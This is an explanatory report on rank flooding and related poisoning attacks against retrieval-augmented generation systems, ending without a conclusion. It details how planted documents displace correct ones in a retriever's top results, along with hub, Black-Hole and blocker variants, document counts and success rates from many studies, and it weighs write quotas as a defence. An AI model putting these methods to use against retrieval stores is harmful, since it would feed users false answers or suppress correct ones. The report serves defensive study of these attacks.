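# Rank flooding in retrieval-augmented generation, and write quotas as a defence

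## How a language model's retrieved documents are chosen, and who can add them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up texts related to a question in a store, then gives them to a language model together with the question. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal policies or this morning's news. Search engines, customer-support assistants and workplace chatbots use RAG.

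The retriever, the component that looks up texts in the store, picks them because they are close to the question. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, point out that it will return any text that looks close, whether or not the text is true. Anyone who can add texts to the store can therefore try to change later answers, which researchers call poisoning. Rank flooding is a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds many texts close to one expected question, so that they fill the small set of texts the retriever passes to the model. One defence is a write quota, a cap on how many texts any one contributor may add. Whether a quota helps depends on how the retriever ranks texts and on who can write to the store.

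### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot over its help pages, and a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. Before the customer asks, the system has already split every document into chunks, which are passages short enough to retrieve separately. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, a chunk is 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or a piece of one) and shares 400 tokens with the next chunk. With these settings, a 10,000-token file becomes 24 chunks. Each chunk is a separate entry in the store, and the retriever ranks these entries rather than whole files.

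An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings are close together. An older file-search tool from OpenAI used 256 numbers per chunk. The store saves the embedding with the text and adds the embedding to a search index.

When the customer's question comes in, the system embeds it too, usually with the same model, and compares the result with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. For a question q and an entry d:

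cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

To get the top of the fraction, multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add up the products. The bottom is the two arrows' lengths multiplied together, where an arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result. Microsoft notes in its search documentation that if every embedding has length 1, the top of the fraction alone gives the same number with slightly less computation.

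Here is a ranking with invented embeddings of only two numbers each. The question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Entry | Embedding | Cosine with the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy for electronics | (5, 12) | 63 / 65 = 0.97 | 1 |
| How to fill in the refund form | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 | 2 |
| Laptop warranty | (0, 2) | 8 / 10 = 0.80 | 3 |
| Delivery times | (1, 0) | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 4 |
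| Staff canteen menu | (−4, 3) | 0 / 25 = 0.00 | 5 |

For the returns policy, the sum is 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63, and the lengths are 5 and 13. The system keeps only the k highest-scoring entries, known as the top-k. With k = 3, it pastes the returns policy, the refund form and the warranty into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from those. It leaves out the delivery page, which therefore has no effect on the answer. An entry's score does not depend on whether the entry is true, who wrote it, or how many near-identical entries are stored with it.

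In an example from OpenAI, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 43%, and one about eating a moon cake scores 28%. The highest-scoring sentence shares no keyword with the question. Searching by meaning is useful because it can find such matches, but it also means that an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact words.

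The value of k is small. OpenAI returns at most 10 results by default and lets developers raise that limit to 50. A larger k makes answers slower and more expensive to produce, and does not reliably improve them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *RAG-Stack* that it could raise or lower quality, depending on chunk size and whether the system compressed the retrieved text. Mohanty and colleagues describe plain ranking by embeddings as the set-up that most deployments use, though many products also rewrite the question, mix in keyword search, or rerank the results with another model.

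Comparing the question with every entry gives an exact ranking but is slow in a large store, so production systems use approximate nearest-neighbour indexes, which skip most entries. One common type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its neighbours and searches by following these links to entries closer and closer to the question. The search can miss an entry that belongs in the top-k.

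It is less clear how often that matters. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that HNSW took about 26% less retrieval time than exact search on 50 queries, with no measurable loss of quality at 10 or 20 results. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical queries against a store of 1,060 documents and got varying sets of documents for 80% of them. These findings can be compatible, since a search may swap one good passage for another. But an entry near the edge of the top-k may reach the model for one query and not when the query is repeated, so any count of how many places an attacker holds is slightly approximate.

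### Three kinds of store and their writers

A writer here is any account, person, agent, tool or site whose content the store accepts. Stores differ greatly in how many writers they have and whether anyone could tell those writers apart afterwards.

The simplest case is a curated collection, such as a company's policy documents, where a few employees decide what goes in. The store typically records which document each chunk came from. For example, the package that *ragR* (2026) describes keeps a collection name, an identifier, the text, the embedding, and source details that give the document and the position within it. These details don't show who uploaded the document, but with so few people uploading, somebody can usually work that out.

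Other stores continuously take in material from wikis, support tickets, customer uploads and crawled web pages. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that chunk, embed and insert new content while answering questions. If the operator wants fresh answers, new entries may become searchable before any check on them has finished. Almost anyone can write to these stores. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as public routes, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as private ones.

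Whether a retrieval store records who wrote its content depends on how that content is imported. A wiki logs the account behind each edit, but the store won't have that record if the import copies only the text. A crawled page comes with an address, which may reveal little about who wrote it. Xu and colleagues propose labelling every entry with its document, source, version and upload batch, so that an operator can withdraw everything from one source at once. The same labels would let an operator count entries by source.

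Retrieved documents can also come from the persistent memory of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools and keeps notes between sessions. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes agents that write one or more new entries after nearly every interaction and later retrieve them by cosine similarity, as in the shop example. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four occasions when an agent writes to memory: when an input includes an instruction to remember something, when a standing instruction requires the agent to save whatever seems useful, when it summarises a long session, and when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. The input dictates what is written only in the first case, and the model selects it in the other three.

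Formally, the agent is the only writer to its memory, but the content it writes may come from a user, a web page, an email or a tool's output. An attacker can therefore plant a memory just by getting the agent to read some text. Dash and colleagues say that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. If many users share one memory, as in some deployments Sharma considers, one person's conversation can affect everyone else's answers.

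The lack of records goes beyond agents. Sulpovar and colleagues argue that the standard RAG pipeline has no way to track authorship, so a deployment that wants one must add it. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are proposing a product to fill it, but others without that product report much the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that vector databases, the usual software for storing embeddings, often carry little information about trust. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer source links or citations with retrieved text, but none provides cryptographic proof of where the stored documents came from.

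Vector databases have access controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes products that give each customer a separate namespace or partition, and others that inherit the row-level permissions of an ordinary database. However, separating customers does not separate two writers who share a store. OpenAI's service, for example, accepts 300 upload requests a minute for each store, however many people are uploading, so a single writer could use the whole allowance. Developers can attach up to 16 labels of their own to each file, and one of these could name the uploader, but only if the developer fills it in.

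### The attacker

Most research on poisoning assumes roughly the same attacker, someone who can add entries to the store but cannot edit or delete other people's entries or change the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *InceptionRAG* (2026) both describe their attacker in nearly those terms.

Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which much of the later research builds on, assumes an attacker who can neither read the store nor query the model, and who may or may not have a copy of the retriever. *ShieldRAG* (2026) assumes the attacker can see the documents. It is safer to design a defence against the more knowledgeable attacker, because many retrievers are public and an attacker can practise on a copy.

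*ToxicRAG* assumes that an attacker can write to the collection, but leaves open whether any particular deployment allows this. Zou and colleagues offer some support for the assumption, citing an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But that example does not fit well with the rule against editing, because changing a wiki page can remove other people's words as well as add new ones. An attacker who can delete the correct passage has less need to outnumber it, and a cap on additions would not stop the deletion.

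Sharma distinguishes between an intruder and a malicious user. An intruder writes directly to the database, perhaps through a misconfiguration or a stolen backup, and so bypasses the code that would apply a quota. The defences against this are to lock the database or to use signed writes, where the system ignores any entry without a valid cryptographic tag. A malicious user is an employee or customer who writes through the normal path. Their entries get valid tags, so an authorisation check finds nothing wrong, but a quota can still limit how many they add. A quota can also limit a legitimate source that an attacker has taken over, a case Xu and colleagues include in their threat model, because the source's entries count against its allowance even though its credentials are valid.

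### Attack success rate

The standard measure of how well poisoning works is the attack success rate. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a wrong answer for each. In the definition that Zou and colleagues use, the rate is the share of those questions to which the poisoned system gives the attacker's answer:

attack success rate = (questions answered with the attacker's answer) / (all target questions)

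If a model gives the planted answer to 90 of 100 target questions, the attack success rate is 90%. This rate depends on what counts as giving the answer. Many experiments only check whether the attacker's answer appears somewhere in the output, so a reply such as "one document gives 90 days, but this looks unreliable" counts as a success for the attacker.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested 100 questions with one poisoned passage each, with and without a defence called TrustRAG. When scored by text matching, the attack succeeded 60 times in both cases, so the defence looked useless. When a second language model judged whether each reply endorsed the wrong answer, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it. The judge marked another 9 or 10 replies in each case as uncertain, so 11 is not a firm figure, but these are too few to account for most of the gap.

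Judges also make mistakes, which can bias their results differently for different systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can still report success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it undercounts successes on the first and overcounts them on the second. They write mainly about jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, but the same arithmetic applies here, as does their warning about repeated attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a rate based on the best of many tries is a poor guide to how often a single try works.

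Papers can also differ in which attempts they count. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) counts only those in which the planted document reached the top-k, so its success rate excludes failed retrievals. The rate also depends on the combination of retriever and model. Zou and colleagues reported 97% in *PoisonedRAG*. Mohanty and colleagues reused its poisoned texts on the same collection of questions and got 79%, and they attributed the difference to their retriever and models. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than others.

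The figure leaves out some harm. If a flood of entries pushes the correct passage out of the top-k and the model declines to answer, or gives some other wrong answer, the attack counts as a failure, but the customer with the laptop still doesn't get the correct answer. A defence can also do harm. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments, switching on TrustRAG with no poison in the store made the attacker's answer appear in 12 more replies out of 100 on one set of questions, again measured by text matching. Studies of defences therefore often report accuracy, the share of correct answers, separately, as *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) does.

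The attack success rate leaves out the number of entries the attacker used, which is its most important omission for judging write quotas. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the rate counts goals met, not attacks made. An attack on a question adds one to the total whether it succeeds with one planted entry or fifty. A cap of ten entries per writer would allow the one-entry attack but block the fifty-entry attack, at least from a single account.

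## What rank flooding is and how it takes over the retrieved results

Rank flooding is a poisoning attack that places enough entries near one question to occupy most or all of the top-k. In the shop example, an attacker who wants the chatbot to promise a 90-day return period would add several short pages about returning laptops, all giving 90 days. The shop's real policy stays in the data store, unedited and as similar to the question as before, but if the attacker's pages fill the top-k, the policy never reaches the model.

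Researchers have not settled on a name for this. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, use "coordinated retrieval poisoning" for several planted passages that make the same false claim in different words. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, also write of coordinated poisoning, and compare it to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses "sybils" for the passages themselves, and its set-up does not depend on how many accounts upload them.

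Sources also differ in what they mean by "flooding". In the work on agent memory, Sharma uses it for paraphrased entries as opposed to identical copies, even in tests with a single planted entry. This report uses it for both copies and paraphrases, whether they come from one account or many. That is closer to the usage of Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), who contrast their one-document attack in *Machine Against the RAG* with "brute-force flooding of the generation context".

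### When a planted entry takes a place

Adding an entry to a store changes the ranking, but not how similar any other entry is to the question. We can therefore find how many places an attacker holds by comparing two sorted lists. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the similarities of the clean entries (those the attacker did not add), and let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the similarities of the attacker's entries, both with the closest first.

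Suppose the attacker holds at least j of the k places. Then its j-th closest entry is in the top-k, so at most k − 1 entries rank above it. The attacker's own closer entries account for j − 1 of these, which leaves room for at most (k − 1) − (j − 1) = k − j clean entries. The next clean entry in line, number k − j + 1, must therefore be further from the question than the attacker's j-th entry. The argument also works in reverse: if the attacker's j-th entry beats that clean entry, at most k − 1 entries rank above it, so it is in the top-k along with the attacker's closer ones. Leaving ties aside, the attacker holds at least j of the k places exactly when

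a_j > c_(k − j + 1)

Take k = 5 and clean entries with similarities 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70.

| Places the attacker wants | Entry that decides it | Similarity it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | its closest | 0.70 |
| 2 | its 2nd closest | 0.75 |
| 3 | its 3rd closest | 0.80 |
| 4 | its 4th closest | 0.85 |
| 5 | its 5th closest | 0.90 |

Three planted entries at 0.72 take one place, because the first beats the clean entry at 0.70 but the second would have to beat the one at 0.75. The model then reads the four best clean entries and one planted entry, and a hundred planted entries at 0.72 would still take only one place. If the three planted entries are at 0.95 instead, they take three places, because the third only has to beat the clean entry at 0.80. The model then reads all three, along with the clean entries at 0.90 and 0.85.

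To take each further place in the results, the attacker needs one more entry, and that entry must outrank a clean entry closer to the question than the last one displaced. The attacker takes all k places only if its k-th closest entry is closer to the question than the closest clean entry in the store.

Planted passages often rank too low to be retrieved. Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages for each of 1,000 questions, with k = 5, and repeated the test four times. They ranked the planted passages against 50 clean ones that a keyword search had already selected. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, but all three did in only 52.9%.

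### Ten documents for ten places

Pathak and Sharma tested what happens when the planted entries are very close to the question. They built a store of 100,000 documents from four public collections on finance, Covid-19, science and medicine. They embedded the documents with BGE-large, an openly available model that produces 1,024 numbers per text, and set k to 10. Their attacker has a copy of the embedding model and targets one question at a time.

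Each planted entry took about one place in the retrieved results. One entry took one place, three took three, five took five, and ten took nearly all ten (9.96 on average over five runs). The planted entries had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the question, while the tenth-closest clean entry had about 0.68. With a gap that wide, the number of places taken depends only on the number of entries planted. With five different embedding models, the attacker still took between 9.7 and 10 places on average.

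Pathak and Sharma count a place as taken whenever a planted entry is closer to the question than the k-th clean entry. This can overcount, as with the three entries at 0.72 above, which count as three places although the attacker holds one. The overcount should matter little when the planted entries are as close as 0.98, and a second test avoids it by counting the entries that a search returned. That test used approximate search on a live HNSW index. The attacker held 9.9 of the 10 places on average, and at least half of them for every target question.

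Both of those tests inserted embeddings directly. To test the whole pipeline, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten documents in ordinary language for each target question, all presenting the same invented code as the correct answer. The documents got past a filter meant to reject suspicious uploads and took all ten places in the results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, then answered from those results. It gave the invented code in 88% of its answers, and never gave it when the documents weren't inserted.

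The invented code makes the cause clear, since the model could not have got it from anywhere else. But it also makes the test unlike most real attacks. No clean document contradicted the code, as a returns policy giving 30 days contradicts a page giving 90, and with all ten places taken, the model had no other source to read. The 88% measures how often a small model repeats a claim when all the retrieved text supports it, not how often a model would accept a plausible falsehood retrieved alongside the truth. Current models may also behave differently.

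### Why a larger store does not raise the cost

Ten attacker documents matter as much in a store of ten million as in a store of 100,000, because the displacement condition compares the attacker's entries only with the clean entries closest to the question, of which there are at most k. If the shop adds a million pages about garden furniture, an attack on the laptop question needs the same number of documents as before.

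Pathak and Sharma make this argument from the geometry, and estimate that an attacker needs about k short passages to take a whole top-k, whatever the size of the store. This fits with the results of Mohanty and colleagues, who got their 79% attack success rate by planting five documents per question in a store of 2.68 million passages. Those five documents were about 0.0002% of the store, but they could fill a top-5.

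A larger store may, however, also contain more good documents about the target question, which raises the similarity score a planted entry needs to be retrieved. If the shop adds ten more pages about returning laptops, the score of the fifth-closest clean entry might rise from 0.70 to 0.85. This would keep out planted entries at 0.72, but not those at 0.95. A larger store therefore helps the defender only if the new pages cover the question under attack and are closer to it than the planted ones.

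For the same reason, the share of a store that an attacker controls is a poor measure of the danger. Li, Guo and Xu instead count the planted entries in the top-k results, and call them a majority when there are more than k/2.

### Holding some of the places

In experiments, the share of planted documents at which answers flip varies. Mohanty and colleagues designed two of their checks on the assumption that a system could recover the correct answer as long as planted documents made up less than half of the top-k. The limit they measured was 21%, 25% or 56%, depending on the collection of questions. At k = 5, a single planted document makes up 20% of the results, just below the lowest of these limits.

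Li, Guo and Xu found something similar with two defences that look for agreement among the retrieved passages. The attack succeeded 23% of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 52% with two and 59% with three, so the largest increase came before the attacker had a majority.

However, an attacker can plant a majority of the passages and still usually fail to get the answer it wants. Lee and Kim gave five language models ten passages per question: six planted, two that supported the correct answer and two ordinary ones. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 16% and 22% of questions, compared with about 1% when nothing was planted. That is far below the 88% in Pathak and Sharma's test. One likely reason is that Lee and Kim included correct passages, though they also used plausible false answers instead of an invented code and counted only exact matches. The choice of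 model does not explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested in both experiments and gave the attacker's answer to only 16% of Lee and Kim's questions.

The models in that experiment still gave far fewer correct answers, falling from 31–47% of questions to 12–19%. Most of the lost answers became refusals or wrong answers that the attacker had not asked for. If the attacker only wants to stop people from learning the truth, taking six places out of ten may be enough.

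### Hubs and the Black-Hole attack

Rank flooding aims many entries at one question, whereas a hub is a single entry that the retriever returns for many unrelated questions. Hubs arise naturally in embedding stores, but an attacker can also make one. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, searched a collection of 5,000 pictures using 25,000 captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a single picture that they had altered slightly ranked first for more than 21,000. They also made hubs that appear only in searches about a chosen concept, such as cars, which fall between rank flooding and a general hub.

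Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe the Black-Hole attack, a way to spread hubs through a whole store without knowing what anyone will ask. It depends on the middle of a cloud of points being almost empty in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. If the points follow a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distance between two of them is on average twice the squared distance from either one to the centre, so two entries are about 1.4 times as far from each other as they are from the centre. In many dimensions, individual distances stay close to these averages, so an entry placed at the centre can be closer to nearly every other entry than that entry's nearest real neighbour is.

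Real embeddings form many clusters, roughly by topic, so the attack puts entries at the centre of each cluster. In the main experiments, Li, Zhou and colleagues used more than 3,000 clusters and added entries equal to 1% of the store. Depending on the embedding model and index, the planted entries filled 65% to 81% of the top-10 places on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. They filled 46% to 59% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 30% to 58% on MS MARCO, which is drawn from Bing searches.

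The paper's headline figure is higher, at 94.4% of questions "successfully attacked", but this counts any question with at least one planted entry in its top 10, whether or not the model gave the attacker's answer. The researchers also found that answers became less accurate. One question-answering system's score for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder set.

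A Black-Hole attack needs more entries as the store grows, whereas a flood does not. One per cent of a 100,000-entry store is 1,000 entries, a hundred times what Pathak and Sharma needed to take over the results for one question. The attack also worked on a store of 138 million documents, where 1% would be 1.38 million entries. When the inserted entries were limited to 0.1% of the store, the share of places taken fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA, from 53% to 17% on Natural Questions and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO. A limit on insertions would therefore have to be much stricter to obstruct a flood of ten entries than to obstruct a Black-Hole attack.

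The attack also needs a different kind of access, because it chooses the embeddings first and attaches text to them afterwards. Someone could do this by tampering with a ready-made dataset that comes with its embeddings, but not by uploading a help page to the shop's store, which computes the embedding from the page. *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root's 2026 master's thesis, reports on a version Root tried that doesn't need such access. The attacker picks out past conversations that lie near the hubs of an agent's memory, without knowing what users will ask later. The retriever returned these conversations for a wide range of later questions, and the agent's answers got worse overall.

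In practice, hubs and floods can overlap. Most of the clusters in the Black-Hole experiments contained 500 to 1,000 entries, so a 1% budget allows about five to ten planted entries per cluster. That is enough to fill much of a top-10, and the displacement condition applies to each question near the centre as it would in a flood. The Black-Hole attack differs from a flood in that it targets whatever questions come in, rather than one question the attacker expects.

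### Blocker documents

A blocker document makes a system refuse to answer one question. Shafran and colleagues, who introduced the idea, give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. The attacker adds one document, which the retriever returns together with clean documents that contain the answer. The model then replies that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe.

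Shafran and colleagues mostly worked with k = 5, so the blocker held one place and clean documents held the other four. The retriever returned the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time, and never for unrelated questions. A blocker is therefore as narrowly aimed as a flood, unlike a hub. But it only has to exceed the similarity of the k-th clean entry, which is the lowest threshold in the displacement condition. Most of the correct evidence is still retrieved, so the blocker's effect depends on how its text influences the model.

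Shafran and colleagues limited their attacker to one document partly for stealth, because a site can detect a burst of fake reviews, especially if they all come from new users. A limit on insertions doesn't stop this attack, since any writer allowed to add one entry can add a blocker.

A refusal alone does not show which attack took place. Shafran and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers filled the results with documents claiming that the context was private, which also led the model to refuse. That would be rank flooding, because it relies on taking most of the places in the results.

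### An honest expert with thirty papers

Suppose a hydrologist uploads thirty papers about one small aquifer to a university's AI research assistant. Nobody else has written much about it. When a student asks how fast the aquifer is refilling, all five passages the assistant retrieves come from the hydrologist's papers.

The displacement condition holds for every place, just as it would for an attacker. If anything, the number of entries looks more suspicious than it would in an attack. With OpenAI's default settings, described earlier, a 10,000-token paper becomes 24 chunks, so thirty papers of that length become 720 entries, while Pathak and Sharma's attacker needed ten. The similarity between passages isn't suspicious either, because papers about the same aquifer should resemble one another.

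Legitimate groups of similar passages are common. Li, Guo and Xu call this "benign co-relevance", and their experiments give some idea of how often it occurs. One version of their defence removes the most tightly related group of passages whenever it finds one among the results. When there was no attack, it still removed a group on about 90% of questions, and accuracy fell from 33% to 19%. Pathak and Sharma also treat a bulk upload of documents on one topic as routine, and as the legitimate case that is hardest to tell apart from their attack.

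The hydrologist's upload is not rank flooding, because rank flooding is a form of poisoning and this upload is meant to inform people, not to mislead them. But the store holds only the text, the embeddings and perhaps the uploader's name, with no record of purpose, so the two cases can look alike. A manufacturer that uploads thirty flattering pages about its own laptop is harder to classify, because every page might be accurate and the aim might still be to crowd out bad reviews.

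The hydrologist's dominance of the results can also do harm, even though it is honest. If the papers share the same error in measuring the water level, all five passages will repeat it, and the student will see what looks like agreement between five sources. If a second hydrologist disagrees but has only one paper in the store, that paper may never appear in the top five.

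## How many inserted documents an attack needs

A write quota can protect answers only if an attacker does more harm with more entries. Pathak and Sharma's attacker used ten entries to take all ten places, but an attacker who wants one wrong answer may not need every place. Other researchers have tested attacks with one to five planted documents per question, and one team added up to twenty to a small store. In some of these tests a single document almost always worked, but in others adding a fifth still helped the attacker.

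### Five texts per question

PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, inserts five texts for each target question into a system that retrieves five per question. Each inserted text has to rank high enough to reach the model and then lead it to the attacker's answer.

Five inserted texts usually outnumber the correct ones easily. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack under way. Most queries had fewer than three relevant passages among the five, and only a few had four.

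In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question on eight language models. The attack succeeded on 80% to 100% of Natural Questions queries, 90% to 100% of HotpotQA queries and 77% to 94% of MS MARCO queries, depending on the model. The planted texts filled an average of 4.8, 5.0 and 4.4 of the five places on the three sets, so the models read almost nothing else. The results therefore can't show whether one of the five texts would have been enough.

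### One text per question

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack called CorruptRAG that adds only one text per question. The attacker writes the text to override the correct passages the model reads with it, so it doesn't need to outnumber them. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer, but can't see the store's contents or the inner workings of the retriever and the model.

The tests of CorruptRAG used two versions of the attack, 100 questions from each of the same three sets, k = 5, and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. PoisonedRAG, restricted to one text, still succeeded on 52% to 83%. Raising k from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG, even though its one text was then retrieved with up to 29 others.

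The same experiments included an older attack whose text is optimised only to be similar to the question. The retriever returned that text for at least 99% of questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 10% of them. An attack's text must reach the top-k to work, but text optimised only for similarity rarely changes the answer.

*ToxicRAG* also uses one document per question, and presents the false answer as an update to older knowledge. The attacker knows the target question and gets the presumed correct answer from a language model. It uses no information about the victim's model or retriever. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions queries, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA queries and 61% to 63% of MS MARCO queries. The four victim models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the same tests, CorruptRAG succeeded on 28% to 77% of queries and one-text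 PoisonedRAG on 22% to 46%, so the success rates in the CorruptRAG paper don't hold in every set-up.

The term "one document" also needs careful interpretation, because the test stores were tiny. The Natural Questions store held between 115 and 127 clean passages, plus 100 planted documents, one for each target question. Planted documents took 47% of the top-5 places, or more than two per question, although only one planted document was about that question. The others pushed out clean text without supporting the false answer. In the less crowded MS MARCO store, with 9,139 clean passages, planted documents held an average of 0.7 places, and the attack still succeeded on more than 60% of questions.

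A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), allows a comparison of one planted text with five. It covers 13 attacks, and its retrieval scores imply five planted texts per question. The team overlaps heavily with CorruptRAG's, and both teams used GPT-4o-mini and the same retriever, with k = 5. The table gives attack success rates, using the second version of CorruptRAG.

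| Attack and question set | One text | Five texts |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 69% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 83% | 81% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | 69% | 81% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 95% | 88% |
| CorruptRAG, HotpotQA | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, MS MARCO | 96% | 96% |

The two teams chose their questions separately and measured similarity differently, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, the five-text column is higher only for PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO. It should be clearly higher throughout if the attacks worked because of the number of inserted texts.

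### More chances to reach the model

An extra entry can help an attacker in two ways. It gives the attacker another chance to get something into the top-k, and once there, it adds weight against any passages that disagree. To separate the two, let r(j) be the share of questions for which exactly j planted entries reach the top-k. Let g(j) be the share of those questions to which the model then gives the attacker's answer. If the model never gives that answer unprompted,

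attack success rate = r(1) × g(1) + r(2) × g(2) + … + r(k) × g(k)

Adding entries changes the r terms. If g(1) is already close to 1, extra entries help mainly on questions where the first one failed to reach the top-k. If the first entry always reaches the top-k, extra entries help only when g rises with j.

Retrieval was the main limit on the *ToxicRAG* attack on MS MARCO. At least one planted document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The model therefore gave the attacker's answer more than nine times out of ten when a planted document was retrieved. Inserting more documents might have raised the 66%, but it could have done little to improve the success rate once one was retrieved.

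In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) measured only whether planted entries reached the model. Their system directs simulated drones and robots that guard the gates of a military site. For each command, it retrieves three rules from a store of 60. The attacker knows the embedding model but not the commands, and writes rules that are close to the typical command.

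One planted rule (1.6% of the store) reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands (85%). With five planted rules (7.7% of the store), the attacker held an average of 2.65 of the three places. Planting more, up to twenty, gained the attacker almost nothing. The displacement condition predicts this plateau if, for some commands, the closest clean rule is closer than any rule the attacker wrote.

These percentages depend on a very small store and on similar commands, nearly all about gates or moving units. A rule that suits so many commands is closer to a hub than to a flood aimed at one question. The researchers also counted an attack as successful when a planted rule reached the model, whatever the model then decided, so the 85% is not an attack success rate in the sense used so far.

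### More weight once there

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one, three and five PoisonedRAG-style passages per question in a system that readily retrieved them. The system answers questions about UK building regulations, such as how wide an escape stair must be. It runs on LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves chunks of text along with facts that a model has extracted from them. The test covered 150 questions, each asked three times.

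Every answer cited the planted passage even when there was only one, so adding more could not meaningfully improve retrieval. The system also gave the model 20 chunks at a time, so five planted passages could not crowd out the real regulations. The questions were split in half, and each half was poisoned separately.

| Planted passages per question | Attacker's answer given (first half / second half) | Correct value missing (first half / second half) |
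|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% / 10.7% | 40.4% / 33.8% |
| 3 | 17.3% / 15.1% | 49.3% / 46.2% |
| 5 | 21.8% / 26.7% | 60.0% / 62.2% |

Averaged over the two halves, the success rate rose from 13% with one planted passage to 16% with three and 24% with five. Here g does rise with the number of planted entries, though using five times as many passages did not quite double the success rate. Going from one passage to five raised the planted share of cited references from about 22% to 42%. The number of clean references per answer also grew, from about 3.5 to 7, so the planted passages took a larger share without replacing the correct evidence.

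All of these rates are far below CorruptRAG's. The experiment used a newer model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and gave it more text to read. The scoring was also strict, counting a reply as a success for the attacker only if it contained the false value, left out the correct one and did not refuse. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

In a separate test, a single-document attack worked, but the strict scoring missed it. The test used one fabricated notice of a 2026 amendment for each of three regulations. All 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule, so a builder who followed any of them would have used the wrong measurement. None counted as a success because each answer also included the correct value, described as the older requirement.

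### A sweep that mixes the two effects

Wang and colleagues varied both the number of planted passages and k, but their attacker, unlike most, can also append text to the user's question before the system searches, for instance through a compromised plug-in. The added text steers the search towards the planted passages and instructs the model to answer a different question. The planted passages should therefore be easier to retrieve than in an ordinary poisoning attack.

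With k = 5, two planted passages were enough for a success rate above 95% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, success rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five, the steepest rise with the number of passages in any of these studies. However, each question set was tested with only one target question and one false answer, so the difference between MS MARCO and the other two sets might come from those particular targets.

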